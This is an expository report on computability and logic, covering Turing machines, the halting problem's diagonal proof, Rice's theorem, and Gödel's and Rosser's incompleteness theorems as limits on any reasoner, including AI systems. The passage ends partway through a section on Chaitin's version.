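# Undecidability and Incompleteness as Limits on Any Reasoner

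## Programs, formal proofs and what counts as a reasoner

Undecidability and incompleteness are limits on calculation and proof that logicians discovered in the 1930s. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable when no single computer program answers every question in it correctly. A set of axioms is incomplete when it neither proves nor refutes some statement in its own language. Kurt Gödel published the main incompleteness theorems in 1931. They show that no consistent set of axioms settles every question about whole numbers if it covers basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every formula of basic logic, whether it has a proof.

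Both results concern what a list of instructions can achieve, regardless of how long the list is, how fast the computer runs or how much information it has. Because the results are so general, people have used them in arguments about human minds and artificial intelligence. If a program could produce all of a mind's conclusions, the theorems apply to that mind, however clever it is.

### Turing machines

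In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) arrived at the Turing machine by considering a person doing a long sum by hand and removing every detail that does not affect the result. The machine has a finite number of internal states, a finite rule table, a tape of squares that are each blank or hold one symbol from a finite set, and a head that reads one square at a time. For each pair of state and symbol, the table fixes what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The table is a function δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q, where Q is the set of states and Σ the set of symbols.

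A Turing machine can print 010101... forever with two rules. In state 1, on a blank square, it writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, on a blank square, it writes 1, moves right and enters state 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* also gives a four-state machine that adds. It represents the number n by a row of n + 1 ones, so the tape for 3 + 4 holds four ones, a 0 and then five ones. The machine erases the first 1, moves right to the 0, changes it to a 1, returns to the left end, erases one more 1 and halts, leaving eight ones, which represent 7.

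A machine's rule table is text, so another machine can read it. Turing converted tables into strings of letters and the letters into digits, which gives every machine a number. The number for his own four-state version of the 010101 printer has 47 digits. He then designed a universal machine, which takes such a description on its tape and does whatever the described machine would do. An ordinary computer running software does the same, so "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable in what follows. Programs can also be inputs to other programs, so a program can be given questions about programs.

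A Turing machine has unlimited tape and no time limit, which makes it more powerful than real hardware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some functions it can compute might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. A proof that a Turing machine can do a job may therefore be of little use to an engineer, but a proof that no Turing machine can do it applies to every computer that anyone could build.

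### Deciding and confirming

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions of the same form, such as "is n a prime number?", with one for each n. A program decides the family if it stops and gives the right answer to every question in it. The halting problem is the family "does this program ever stop on this input?", and Turing's argument, in its modern form, shows that no program decides it.

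Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. A single yes-or-no question is always decidable, because either the program that just prints "yes" or the one that just prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Any finite family is decidable too, since a program can store a table of the answers. Undecidability also leaves open how many questions in an infinite family a resourceful person might settle one at a time. Turing made this point after showing that no program produces the infinite sequence recording which machines go on printing digits forever. He added that, so far as anyone knew, any given number of its entries might still be calculable, "but not by a uniform process", and that at some point getting further would require an essentially new method.

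For some families of questions that no program can decide, a program can still confirm one of the two answers whenever it is correct. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, illustrates the idea. It holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (10 = 3 + 7). A simple program can go through 4, 6, 8 and so on, try all the pairs of primes for each, and stop if it finds an even number with no such pair. If the conjecture is false, the program will eventually stop and show that it is false. If the conjecture is true, the program will run forever, and no length of running time will prove it. The University of Aveiro's *Goldbach conjecture verification* records a search of this kind that reached 4 × 10^18 in April 2012 without finding an exception, with a second check over the first tenth of the range by May 2013. That may be good evidence, but it is not a proof, because infinitely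 many even numbers remain unchecked.

So the search can confirm that an exception exists, but it can never confirm that none does. The halting problem has the same asymmetry. Running a program will confirm that it stops, if it does, but a program that hasn't stopped yet may stop later or run forever. If a second method could confirm every case in which a program never stops, the two methods together would decide whether any program stops, because we could alternate between them one step at a time and one would eventually finish.

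Goldbach's conjecture is one of many claims that this report calls checkable universal statements, meaning claims that every whole number has some property that a program can test. For any such statement, a program can search for an exception and stop if it finds one, so the statement is true exactly when the program never stops. A program that decided the halting problem would therefore decide all of these statements. Logicians call this kind of translation a reduction. It turns each question in one family into a question in another, so that a solution to the second would solve the first.

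Problems are usually proved undecidable by reduction, which means translating a problem already known to be undecidable into the new one. This direction is easy to get backwards. For example, suppose a program could decide whether any given program ever prints the symbol 0. To find out whether some program halts, we could alter it so that it prints a spare symbol wherever it would have printed 0, treats that symbol as 0 from then on, and prints a real 0 just before it would stop. The altered program prints 0 exactly when the original halts. We could then use the first program to decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such program exists. In 1947, the logician Emil Post used a reduction to show that an existing problem in algebra, the word problem for semigroups, is undecidable.

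### Formal theories

A search can refute Goldbach's conjecture but cannot establish it. Establishing it requires a proof, and "proof" must be defined as precisely as "program".

A formal theory consists of a precise language, some axioms and some rules of inference, all of which a program can recognise. A proof in the theory is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A program can check a proof without understanding it, by comparing each line with the axioms and rules. In *Gödel's Proof*, Peter Suber warns against confusing this test with a test of whether a statement has a proof at all, which reasonably powerful theories usually lack.

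A program can always list the theorems of a formal system. Turing described a machine that numbers all possible proofs and carries them out in order, so that every provable formula eventually turns up. Provability is therefore another property that a program can confirm. A mathematician who has looked for a proof and failed is in the same position as someone running the Goldbach search, because the proof may not exist or may be the next one on the list.

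Two theories recur throughout the subject, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, with rules for adding and multiplying and the principle of mathematical induction. ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of mathematics. A mechanical procedure can list the axioms of each theory, and according to lecture notes from the University of Birmingham, there is strong evidence that both are consistent.

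A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is the stronger condition. For example, a theory whose only axiom is that there is a largest whole number is consistent but not sound, because the axiom is false. A theory is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. A statement is independent of a theory that proves neither, though a different theory may well prove it.

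Logicians also use "complete" in another sense, and Gödel proved a theorem about each. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the completeness of logic, which means that all logically valid formulas are provable, from the completeness missing in the theories Gödel examined in 1931, which can neither prove nor refute some sentences of their languages. A theory can be incomplete simply because it lacks a needed axiom. Gödel's incompleteness theorem concerns theories that can't be completed by adding axioms, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, every consistent extension that is still a formal theory is also incomplete.

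If a theory is consistent and complete, the machine that lists its theorems can be used to decide whether it proves a given statement A. Completeness guarantees that either A or its negation will eventually appear in the list. If A appears, the answer is yes. If the negation appears, consistency rules out a proof of A, so the answer is no. Turing gave this argument in 1936 to explain how his result differed from Gödel's. If Gödel had instead proved completeness, a decision method would have followed immediately.

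In Paris in 1900, the German mathematician David Hilbert declared that every definite mathematical problem can be settled. From 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program*, he wanted mathematicians to put all of mathematics into axiomatic form and then prove, by elementary reasoning about strings of signs, that no contradiction can follow. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann called the search for a decision method for basic logic the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected it to succeed. Others did not, including the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who was glad because such a method would put mathematicians out of work. Gödel announced his first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930, and the version published in 1931 ended the hope of a complete theory. A mechanical process might still have been able to sort statements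 into provable, refutable and neither, but Church and Turing ruled this out in 1936. Hilbert and Ackermann cut the sentence stating their expectation from the 1938 edition of their book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* (the German word means "decision problem"), Gödel's first theorem was already enough to prove the 1936 result, but nobody noticed for more than thirty years.

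### The Church–Turing thesis and what it covers

To prove that no mechanical method can solve a problem, Church and Turing first had to define "mechanical method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for the informal idea. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the result in finitely many steps if followed without error, can be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything that such a method can.

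The Church–Turing thesis has no strict proof, because one side of it is an informal notion, and Turing admitted that arguments for it must be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". His main argument considers a person calculating with pencil and paper. Nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 at a glance, so a person takes in only a limited number of symbols at once. Turing supposed that the number of relevant states of mind is also finite, and that each elementary step changes at most one symbol. A machine with one state for each state of mind can then do the person's work. He also offered a variant that avoids "states of mind", in which the person does one step per sitting and leaves a written note on how to go on, so that the notes and the tape determine the rest of the calculation.

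The other support for the thesis is that very different definitions agree. Church's definition used a calculus of repeated substitution, without a machine, and it picks out exactly the same functions as Turing's. Gödel had found Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory, and he seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's analysis.

The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rote. Whether some physical device could calculate more is a question for physics. Even so, arguments about minds rely heavily on the thesis. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, observes that people can read theorems about Turing machines as absolute limits on computing agents because of the thesis.

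A reasoner here is any system that reaches conclusions: a person, a committee, a program, or a superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms people at thinking). The theorems apply to a reasoner if and only if a program could list its conclusions. The program must exist, but nobody needs to have it or be able to write it. An AI running on an ordinary digital computer meets this condition, because a program can run the AI on one question after another and list its answers. A committee of such AIs also meets it, because one program can run the members in turn and pass messages between them. Extra speed or memory doesn't change this.

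Taken literally, though, the condition is too easy to meet, because a mortal thinker reaches only finitely many conclusions and some program can print any given finite list. The condition is a real restriction only if we idealise the reasoner as Turing idealised his calculating clerk. We keep its methods, give it unlimited time and paper, and ask whether a program could list everything it would come to accept. Whether a program could do so for a human brain is disputed.

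A reasoner may also change its methods, and Turing thought that mathematicians do. In a letter of about 1940 to his mentor Max Newman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he refused to tie mathematics to one fixed proof-checking machine, because choosing a better machine brings provability closer to truth. But if a program could also make those choices, then it and the machines it chose would amount to one larger program, and the theorems would apply to that program.

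What exactly do the theorems rule out for a reasoner of this kind? How much of that affects the problems that mathematicians, engineers and AI developers want solved? Does any of it separate people from machines, as some philosophers have argued?

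## Impossibility proofs about programs: the halting problem and Rice's theorem

If a program could list all of a reasoner's conclusions, that reasoner cannot correctly answer every question of the form "does this program ever stop on this input?" The proof takes a few lines.

### The diagonal proof

Suppose a program H decides the halting problem. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always finishes, and it prints "halts" if p stops on x and "runs forever" if p does not. From H we can build another program, D, which takes the text of a program p as input and works in two steps.

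1. D runs H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
2. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops at once.

Suppose D runs on its own text. If H prints "halts" for this case, D loops forever, so H is wrong. If H prints "runs forever", D stops, so H is also wrong. But we assumed that H is always right, so no such H exists.

A program can run on its own text, just as a program that counts words can count the words in its own source file. The proof needs only that programs are text, that one program can run another as a part of itself, and that a program can do one thing or the opposite depending on an output. Logicians call the argument diagonal because it can be pictured as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each entry records whether the row's program stops on the column's text. D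 reverses the entries on the diagonal, so its behaviour differs from every row in at least one place. This is a contradiction, because D is a program and should therefore have a row.

Turing did not publish this argument. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in his 1936 paper, whose machines are designed to run forever. Turing used a result about machines that print digits forever to show that no program can tell which machines ever print a 0. Hamkins and Nenu find the halting argument in a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because his printing problem and the halting problem are easy to translate into each other.

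The proof assumes a perfect H, but we can build a D from any program meant to predict halting. Suppose H runs p for a million steps, then prints "halts" if p has stopped and "runs forever" if it hasn't. The matching D starts by running H on D itself, which takes more than a million steps. D is still running at the cut-off, so H prints "runs forever". D then stops, which makes the prediction wrong.

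A more sophisticated H will also fail on its own D, in one of three ways. If H prints "halts", D runs forever. If H prints "runs forever", D halts. If H never finishes, D also runs forever, waiting for H's answer. An H that never gives a wrong answer must therefore give no answer for D, so anyone who knows that H never errs can conclude that D runs forever.

### Size, speed, learning and chance

The proof doesn't depend on how H works. H could be ten lines long or contain every theorem that mathematicians have ever proved, and D would be slightly longer than H in either case. Making H faster doesn't help because the proof doesn't depend on how many steps H takes. We could add a line to H that gives the right answer about D, but the patched program would have a new D of its own. A program that keeps patching itself also has such a D, since it is still one program.

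A machine-learning system that has finished training is a fixed program whose stored numbers summarise the training data. One that keeps learning during use is, at any moment, a program plus the data it has received so far. We can copy the program and the data into D, and the proof works as before. To escape the proof, the system would need an endless supply of data that no program could generate, such as a list of correct halting answers, and the answers would then come from the data rather than from the learning.

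Programs that toss coins need a separate argument, because D can't predict how the tosses will fall. Suppose a randomised decider answers correctly with probability above one half for each program and input. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) proves that an ordinary program could then do the same job without coins. If the coins are fair, this program runs the decider for t steps on every sequence of t tosses, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and prints an answer as soon as more than half of the sequences lead to it. With ten tosses, 513 of the 1,024 sequences are enough.

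This method always finishes. The right answer has a total probability above one half, and every run that reaches an answer uses only finitely many tosses, so for some t more than half of the sequences of t tosses must lead to the right answer. The method is also always right, since two different answers can't both have more than half of the sequences. It may be very slow, because the number of sequences doubles with each toss, but decidability doesn't depend on speed. A randomised decider for halting would therefore give us an ordinary one, which is impossible.

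A coin toss answers any halting question correctly with probability one half. No program, even one that uses randomness, does better than this on every halting question, though a program may do far better on most of them.

*On Randomized Computational Models and Complexity Classes* (Antonelli, Dal Lago and Pistone, 2024) traces the study of what chance adds to computation to a 1956 paper, which asked whether a machine with a random element can do anything that a deterministic machine cannot. The answer was no, provided that a program can calculate the bias of the machine's coin (its probability of landing heads) to any number of digits. The condition is necessary because, if the digits of the bias encoded the answers to all halting questions, anyone could read off the answers by tossing the coin often enough, though someone would first have to make such a coin. Chance does exceed programs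 in one sense, since a machine that prints random digits forever will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program produces. *Hypercomputation* classes this as a power that nobody can harness, because the digits don't answer any question.

### The order of the quantifiers

The halting theorem shows that every program that tries to decide halting gets some case wrong or leaves it unanswered. This is easily overstated as the claim that all such programs fail on the same case, which does not follow. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

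For any single question, some program prints the right answer. H fails on D, which contains it, but one of two one-line programs, "print halts" and "print runs forever", is right about D.

The halting problem can be undecidable even for a single program if its input varies. Davis stated the problem this way, for one machine at a time. Hamkins and Nenu explain that if the machine is universal, meaning that it can run any program, no program can decide which inputs make the machine stop.

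For any single program, we can correctly answer whether it halts with one of two one-line programs, one that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no". Neither gives a reason for its answer, and we may not know which is right. We could also require a proof from a fixed set of axioms, but this can be impossible even for a single program, because the program may run forever while the axioms are too weak to prove that it does.

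### Being right without knowing when

Running a program will confirm that it stops, if it does, but another program can also recognise some cases in which it runs forever. If a machine returns to an earlier configuration, with the same state, head position and tape contents, it will repeat the same steps forever. A program that records the machine's past configurations can detect this.

As Hamkins and Nenu note, the difficulty lies with programs that run forever without repeating themselves. They describe a program that looks for larger and larger twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are not, the program will eventually find the last pair and then keep searching ever larger numbers, so there will be no loop to detect.

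A reasoner can avoid this difficulty if it doesn't have to announce when it has finished. It displays "runs forever" as a provisional answer while it runs the program, and changes the display to "halts" if the program stops. For every program and every input, including D, it changes its answer at most once and is correct from some moment on. "Halts" is always final, but the reasoner gives no signal of whether "runs forever" is final or will change later.

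*Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam, 1965) studies procedures that may change their answers any finite number of times. Such a procedure is right in the limit if the answer it settles on is correct. The halting problem is undecidable, but a program can be right in the limit on every instance of it.

Turing's original problem, whether a machine goes on printing digits forever, is harder than the halting problem. Even a program that may revise its answers cannot always settle on the right one, by another diagonal argument. Suppose a program G gives provisional answers about whether any program prints finitely or infinitely many digits on a given input, and always settles on the right answer. We can then build a program E that takes the text of a program p and follows G's answers about p running on p's own text. E prints a digit at each step where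 G's current answer is "finitely many", and prints nothing while the answer is "infinitely many". Now consider E running on its own text. If G settles on "finitely many", E goes on printing forever. If G settles on "infinitely many", E stops printing. G settles on the wrong answer in both cases, so no such program can exist.

### Rice's theorem

Halting is only one aspect of what a program does. A user may care more about whether the program ever deletes a file, or whether it calculates tax correctly. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no program can decide questions of this kind either. The theorem applies to any property of programs that meets two conditions.

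- The property concerns behaviour. If two programs produce the same outputs from the same inputs, then either both have the property or both lack it.
- Some programs have the property and others do not.

The question "Does this program ever print 7?" meets both conditions. The answer is the same for any two programs with the same output, and it is yes for a program that prints 7 and stops but no for one that prints 8 and stops. Suppose a program S decides this question. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, we write a new program w that does the following.

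1. Run p on x, and discard anything that p prints.
2. Print 7.

If p stops on x, then w reaches its second step and prints 7. If p runs forever, w never reaches that step and prints nothing. So we can tell from S's answer about w whether p stops on x. We never need to run w, since S takes only its text. Because no program can decide halting, S can't exist.

The same wrapper proves the general theorem, because its second step can be any program. We take any property that meets the two conditions, and a silent program that runs forever and prints nothing. If the silent program lacks the property, we choose a program A that has it and replace "print 7" with "behave like A". Then w has the property if p stops, because it behaves like A, and lacks it if p runs forever, because it behaves like the silent program. If the silent program has the property, as it does when the property is "never prints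 7", we use a program that lacks it as the second step and read the decider's answers the other way round. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) sets out the proof this way, starting from the silent program.

Brossard's (2026) preprint, *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, gives a proof that doesn't ask whether the silent program has the property. The proof uses two wrappers around the same hidden calculation. If the calculation ends, one wrapper behaves like a program with the property and the other like a program without it, so a decider must give different answers for them. If the calculation never ends, the wrappers behave identically, so the decider must give the same answer for both. Comparing the two answers therefore reveals whether the calculation ends. The hidden calculation searches for whole numbers that solve a polynomial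 equation, and whether such numbers exist is also undecidable in general. Brossard checked the proof with Rocq, a program that verifies formal proofs.

The theorem covers even very simple behaviour. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), no program can decide whether a given program computes the function that adds 1 to a number. For any program p, we can write another program that takes a number n, runs p for n steps, and returns n + 1 if p is still running and 0 if it has stopped. This new program adds 1 to every number if and only if p runs forever, so deciding whether it does would also decide whether p halts.

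Although no program can decide such properties, a program can confirm some of them. Rice treated programs as listing numbers and asked which properties of the list a program can confirm whenever they hold. A program can confirm that the list contains 7 by running the program that produces it and waiting for 7 to appear. No program can confirm in general that a list is empty or that it is infinite. Rice conjectured that a program can confirm a property only if, whenever the property holds, some finite part of the list guarantees it, and logicians have since proved this. Therefore no general method can confirm that a program will never do a given thing, which is why Rice's theorem appears in arguments about AI safety.

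### What falls outside Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains a print instruction, because two programs can behave identically and have different texts. A program can easily check these properties in another program, and the results can give partial information about behaviour. For example, a program with no print instruction never prints 7, although a program with one may never print 7 either.

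Questions with a time limit are also decidable. To find out whether a program prints 7 in its first million steps, we run it for a million steps. This again isn't a behavioural property in Rice's sense, since a fast program and a slow one can have the same output.

Another way out is to restrict the programming language. If a language allows only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop begins, every program in it stops on every input, and the halting problem disappears. But Rice showed that questions about what a program does over all its inputs remain undecidable even if every program always stops. The program that returns either n + 1 or 0 can be written in such a language, since it needs only a loop of n rounds. We can find out what any program in the language does on one input by running it, but no program decides, for every program in the language, whether it ever returns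 0.

Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for every program, so it can still be possible to prove that a particular program has some property. For example, a programmer can write a program together with a proof that it never prints 7. Rice remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) contains a similar caution.

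### The trade-off for tools

Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions about the behaviour of programs, such as whether they halt. We would like it to always be right, always give an answer, and accept every program. The theorems rule out having all three properties at once, but for any two of them, some trivial tool has both.

| What the tool gives up | A trivial tool | A more useful tool |
|---|---|---|
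| Being always right | Prints "halts" for everything | Runs the program for a million steps and assumes that it runs forever if it hasn't stopped |
| Always answering | Prints "don't know" for everything | Looks for a proof that the program stops, or that it doesn't, and reports only what it can prove |
| Accepting every program | Accepts one program and stores the answer | Accepts only programs whose loops have a fixed number of rounds |

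Since the trivial tools also satisfy the theorems, what matters in practice is how much a tool has to give up on the programs people actually write. Tests of termination tools, which try to prove that programs stop, provide figures for this that the theorems don't.

Engineers can often choose a kind of error that does little damage. For example, a tool that checks for division by zero can flag every program it cannot prove safe. It will raise some false alarms, but it won't miss a real fault. If the program being checked is a spell-checker, the false alarms might be a worse nuisance than the faults, but for an aircraft's control software they may be worth tolerating.

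Any halting tool that is never wrong can also be improved, so there is no best one. If the tool may print "don't know", we build its D to loop forever on that answer too. The tool would be wrong if it printed "halts" or "runs forever" about D running on its own text, so it must print "don't know" or nothing, and either way D runs forever. Adding this fact to the tool gives a new tool that is still never wrong and answers one more question. The new tool has its own D, so we can repeat this step without end. Every error-free tool leaves some halting question unanswered, but for each halting question, some error-free tool answers it.

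### Finite machines

Every real computer has a finite memory, so some people dismiss the halting problem as irrelevant to real machines. Suppose a machine's entire state is stored in 300 bits of memory and it receives no input while it runs. It has 2^300 possible configurations. If it is still running after 2^300 steps, it must have been in some configuration twice, and it will repeat itself forever. One program can therefore decide halting for all such machines by running each one and counting its steps. Brossard notes that limits on running time and memory make behavioural properties decidable by exhaustive enumeration, and engineers use this in bounded model checking.

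But 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90, while common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80. A computer that took 10^18 steps a second would need more than 10^54 times the present age of the universe to reach the cut-off. 300 bits can hold only about 37 characters of plain text, and an ordinary laptop has over a hundred billion bits of memory. Decidability in principle therefore doesn't help anyone who has to count all the way to the cut-off.

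Machines with unlimited tape, started on a blank tape, also have a cut-off for each size, because among the finitely many machines with n states that ever stop, one takes the longest. For machines with two symbols, the number of steps it takes is the Busy Beaver number BB(n). But no program can calculate this cut-off for every n, because such a program could be used to decide halting.

For many programs, there is a quicker way to decide the finite cases than running the machine. A person can see at a glance, for example, that a loop of a trillion rounds will end. But the diagonal argument also works with a time limit, and it shows that no shortcut works for all programs. Suppose that a program F decides whether any program stops within T steps, and that F itself always takes far fewer than T steps. Let D be a program that takes a program p as input and runs F to find out whether p stops within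 T steps on its own text. D then loops forever if F answers yes and stops if F answers no. When D runs on its own text, it stops within T steps exactly when F answers that it doesn't, so F is wrong about D. Any such F must therefore either be wrong about some program or take roughly as long as running that program would.

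## Impossibility proofs about axioms: Gödel's two theorems

A program can search through all the proofs of a formal theory, so the halting theorem also limits what axioms can prove. Suppose a sound formal theory T settled every statement of the form "program p halts on input x" by proving either the statement or its negation. To find out whether a program halts, we could list T's proofs until one ended in "p halts on x" or "p runs forever on x". The search would finish because T settles every such statement, and the answer would be right because T is sound. This procedure would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So every sound formal theory that can express these statements leaves some of them unsettled.

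This is a slightly weak form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which needs only consistency.

### Programs as numbers

The theory T doesn't need symbols for programs to express statements about them. Apart from logical symbols, PA has symbols only for zero, adding 1, addition and multiplication. The full record of a program's run is a text, which we can code as a number, as Turing did with rule tables. We can then write "x is the number of a record in which p stops" as a condition on x in PA's symbols, and "p halts" becomes "some number x meets this condition". Gödel worked out such a translation for formulas and proofs in 1931, before Turing had defined his machines.

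If p halts, T can prove it, because checking the record of a finished run is a long calculation. So if T is sound, the halting statements it leaves unsettled are all about programs that run forever. Checking a run needs very little arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first theorem already applies to Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms and no principle of induction. It also applies to theories about other subjects, such as ZFC, if we can translate Robinson arithmetic into them.

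The statements a theory leaves unsettled can be about ordinary polynomial equations. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson that, for any program, we can write down a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program halts. So for every sound theory of this kind, some polynomial equation has no whole-number solution, but the theory can't prove this.

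### Gödel's sentence

Gödel's proof constructs a statement that T can neither prove nor disprove, and we can construct one using a program. Let S be the program that takes the text of a program p, searches T's proofs for one of "p runs forever on its own text", and stops if it finds one. Let G be the statement "S runs forever on its own text". When S runs on its own text, it searches for a proof of G, so G is true exactly when T has no proof of G.

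If T proved G, S would find the proof and stop. T would then also prove that S stops, by checking the run, so it would prove both G and its negation. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G, so S runs forever and G is true. If T refuted G, it would prove the false statement that S stops, so a sound T doesn't refute G either.

Gödel had no programs to work with, so he used a formula for "x is the number of a proof of the formula with number y". Logicians later drew a general lemma from his method. For any property of numbers that the language can express, we can construct a sentence D for which T proves "D if and only if the number of D has the property". Gödel's sentence comes from the property of not being the number of a provable sentence. People often paraphrase it as "this sentence is not provable", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading too much into this,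 because the lemma guarantees only that D has the same truth value as the statement that its number has the property. Read literally, Gödel's sentence is the claim that no whole number is the number of a certain kind of proof, so it is a checkable universal statement, like Goldbach's conjecture.

### Rosser's strengthening

The argument that T doesn't refute G requires more than T's consistency. A consistent theory could prove the false statement that S stops, and no calculation would contradict it, because S would keep running. Gödel excluded this case by assuming ω-consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every natural number.

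Gödel could have assumed soundness, and he had reached incompleteness by thinking about truth. In 1930 he noticed that the language of arithmetic can define which sentences are provable but not which are true, so the two collections must differ. But some philosophers around him in Vienna considered the notion of truth suspicious or even nonsensical, and he worked hard to keep it out of his proof.

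In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough for incompleteness. His sentence R is equivalent to the claim that for every proof of R there is a shorter refutation of R. Suppose T proves R. Only finitely many texts are shorter than that proof. If one of them refutes R, T is inconsistent. If none does, T can prove that none does, which contradicts R, so T is again inconsistent. If T instead refutes R, a similar check of the texts up to the length of the refutation also leads to a contradiction.

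In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a proof that uses only programs. He notes that a 1967 textbook by Kleene contains essentially the same argument. The proof starts from an easier task than the halting problem. Given a program that may print "yes", print "no" or run forever, we have to guess "yes" or "no". The guess must be right if the program prints an answer. If the program runs forever, either guess will do, but we still have to make one.

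No program can do even this. Suppose a program P could. Then we could build a program Q that takes the text of a program p, uses P to predict what p prints when given its own text, and prints the opposite. Q always finishes because P does. When Q is given its own text, it prints the opposite of what P predicts, so P's prediction is wrong, which contradicts our assumption.

Suppose a theory includes Robinson arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. If the theory were consistent and complete, we could build such a P by searching its proofs for either a proof or a refutation of "this program prints yes". The search would always end because the theory is complete. If the program does print an answer, the theory can prove which one, since the run can be checked step by step, and consistency rules out a proof of the opposite. The theory might be wrong about programs that run forever, but P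 may give either answer for those. So no such theory is both consistent and complete.

### What "true but unprovable" means

Books often describe Gödel's sentence G as "true but unprovable", where "unprovable" means unprovable in T. If we add G to T as an axiom, the new theory proves G in one line, and it is sound if T is. "True" means that S runs forever, and we know this only if we know that T is consistent. The qualification "in T" matters more for ZFC, because proving a statement that is unprovable in ZFC requires a principle beyond those mathematicians ordinarily use.

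A checkable universal statement that is independent of T must be true. If it were false, some number would be an exception, and T could refute the statement by checking that number. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would therefore also prove Goldbach's conjecture. This argument doesn't work for more complicated statements such as "There are infinitely many twin primes". That statement has no single counterexample that a program could check, so proving it independent of PA wouldn't settle whether it is true.

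### The second theorem

The argument from "T is consistent" to G can be carried out in T itself if T has a little more arithmetic than Robinson's theory. PA has more than enough. Let Con(T) be the statement that no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1. Such a T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and we have seen that a consistent T doesn't. So no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. The mathematician John von Neumann heard Gödel announce the first theorem in Königsberg, worked out this consequence independently, and wrote to Gödel about it on 20 November 1930.

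The theorem still allows proofs of T's consistency by other means. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved it with elementary methods plus induction along an ordering much longer than that of the whole numbers. But the theorem did defeat Hilbert's plan, because PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove the consistency of ZFC, which implies its own. A proof of Con(T) within T would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends the limit from a theory's consistency to the correctness of its proofs.

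The second theorem also depends on how we express consistency. Suppose we count a proof of a statement only if no refutation of that statement has a smaller Gödel number. If T is consistent, every proof still counts. But T can now prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in this sense, because it has a refutation of 0 = 1 and can check that none of the finitely many smaller numbers encodes a proof of 0 = 1. This doesn't give T a proof of Con(T), because T can't prove that the new definition agrees with the usual one.

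### Consistent but wrong

If PA is consistent, then adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces another consistent theory. If the new theory contained a contradiction, PA alone could prove Con(PA) by assuming the opposite and deriving the contradiction. The second theorem rules this out.

The new theory proves that some number is the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. It also proves that 0 is not such a number, that 1 is not, and so on for every whole number. These results never produce a contradiction, because a proof has finitely many lines and can't combine infinitely many cases. All the theory's axioms hold in certain structures that contain the ordinary whole numbers followed by extra elements larger than all of them. The supposed proof of 0 = 1 corresponds to one of these extra elements.

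A consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic is therefore always right when it proves that a program runs forever, because if the program stopped, the theory would also prove that it stops. But the theory may prove that a program stops when it actually runs forever. Anyone who trusted PA plus "PA is inconsistent" would expect a search for contradictions in PA to succeed, but the search would never end.

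### Chaitin's version

Gregory Chaitin found another proof of incompleteness, based on program length. The complexity of a text is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program prints them, but printing a typical record of a million coin tosses takes a program about as long as the record.

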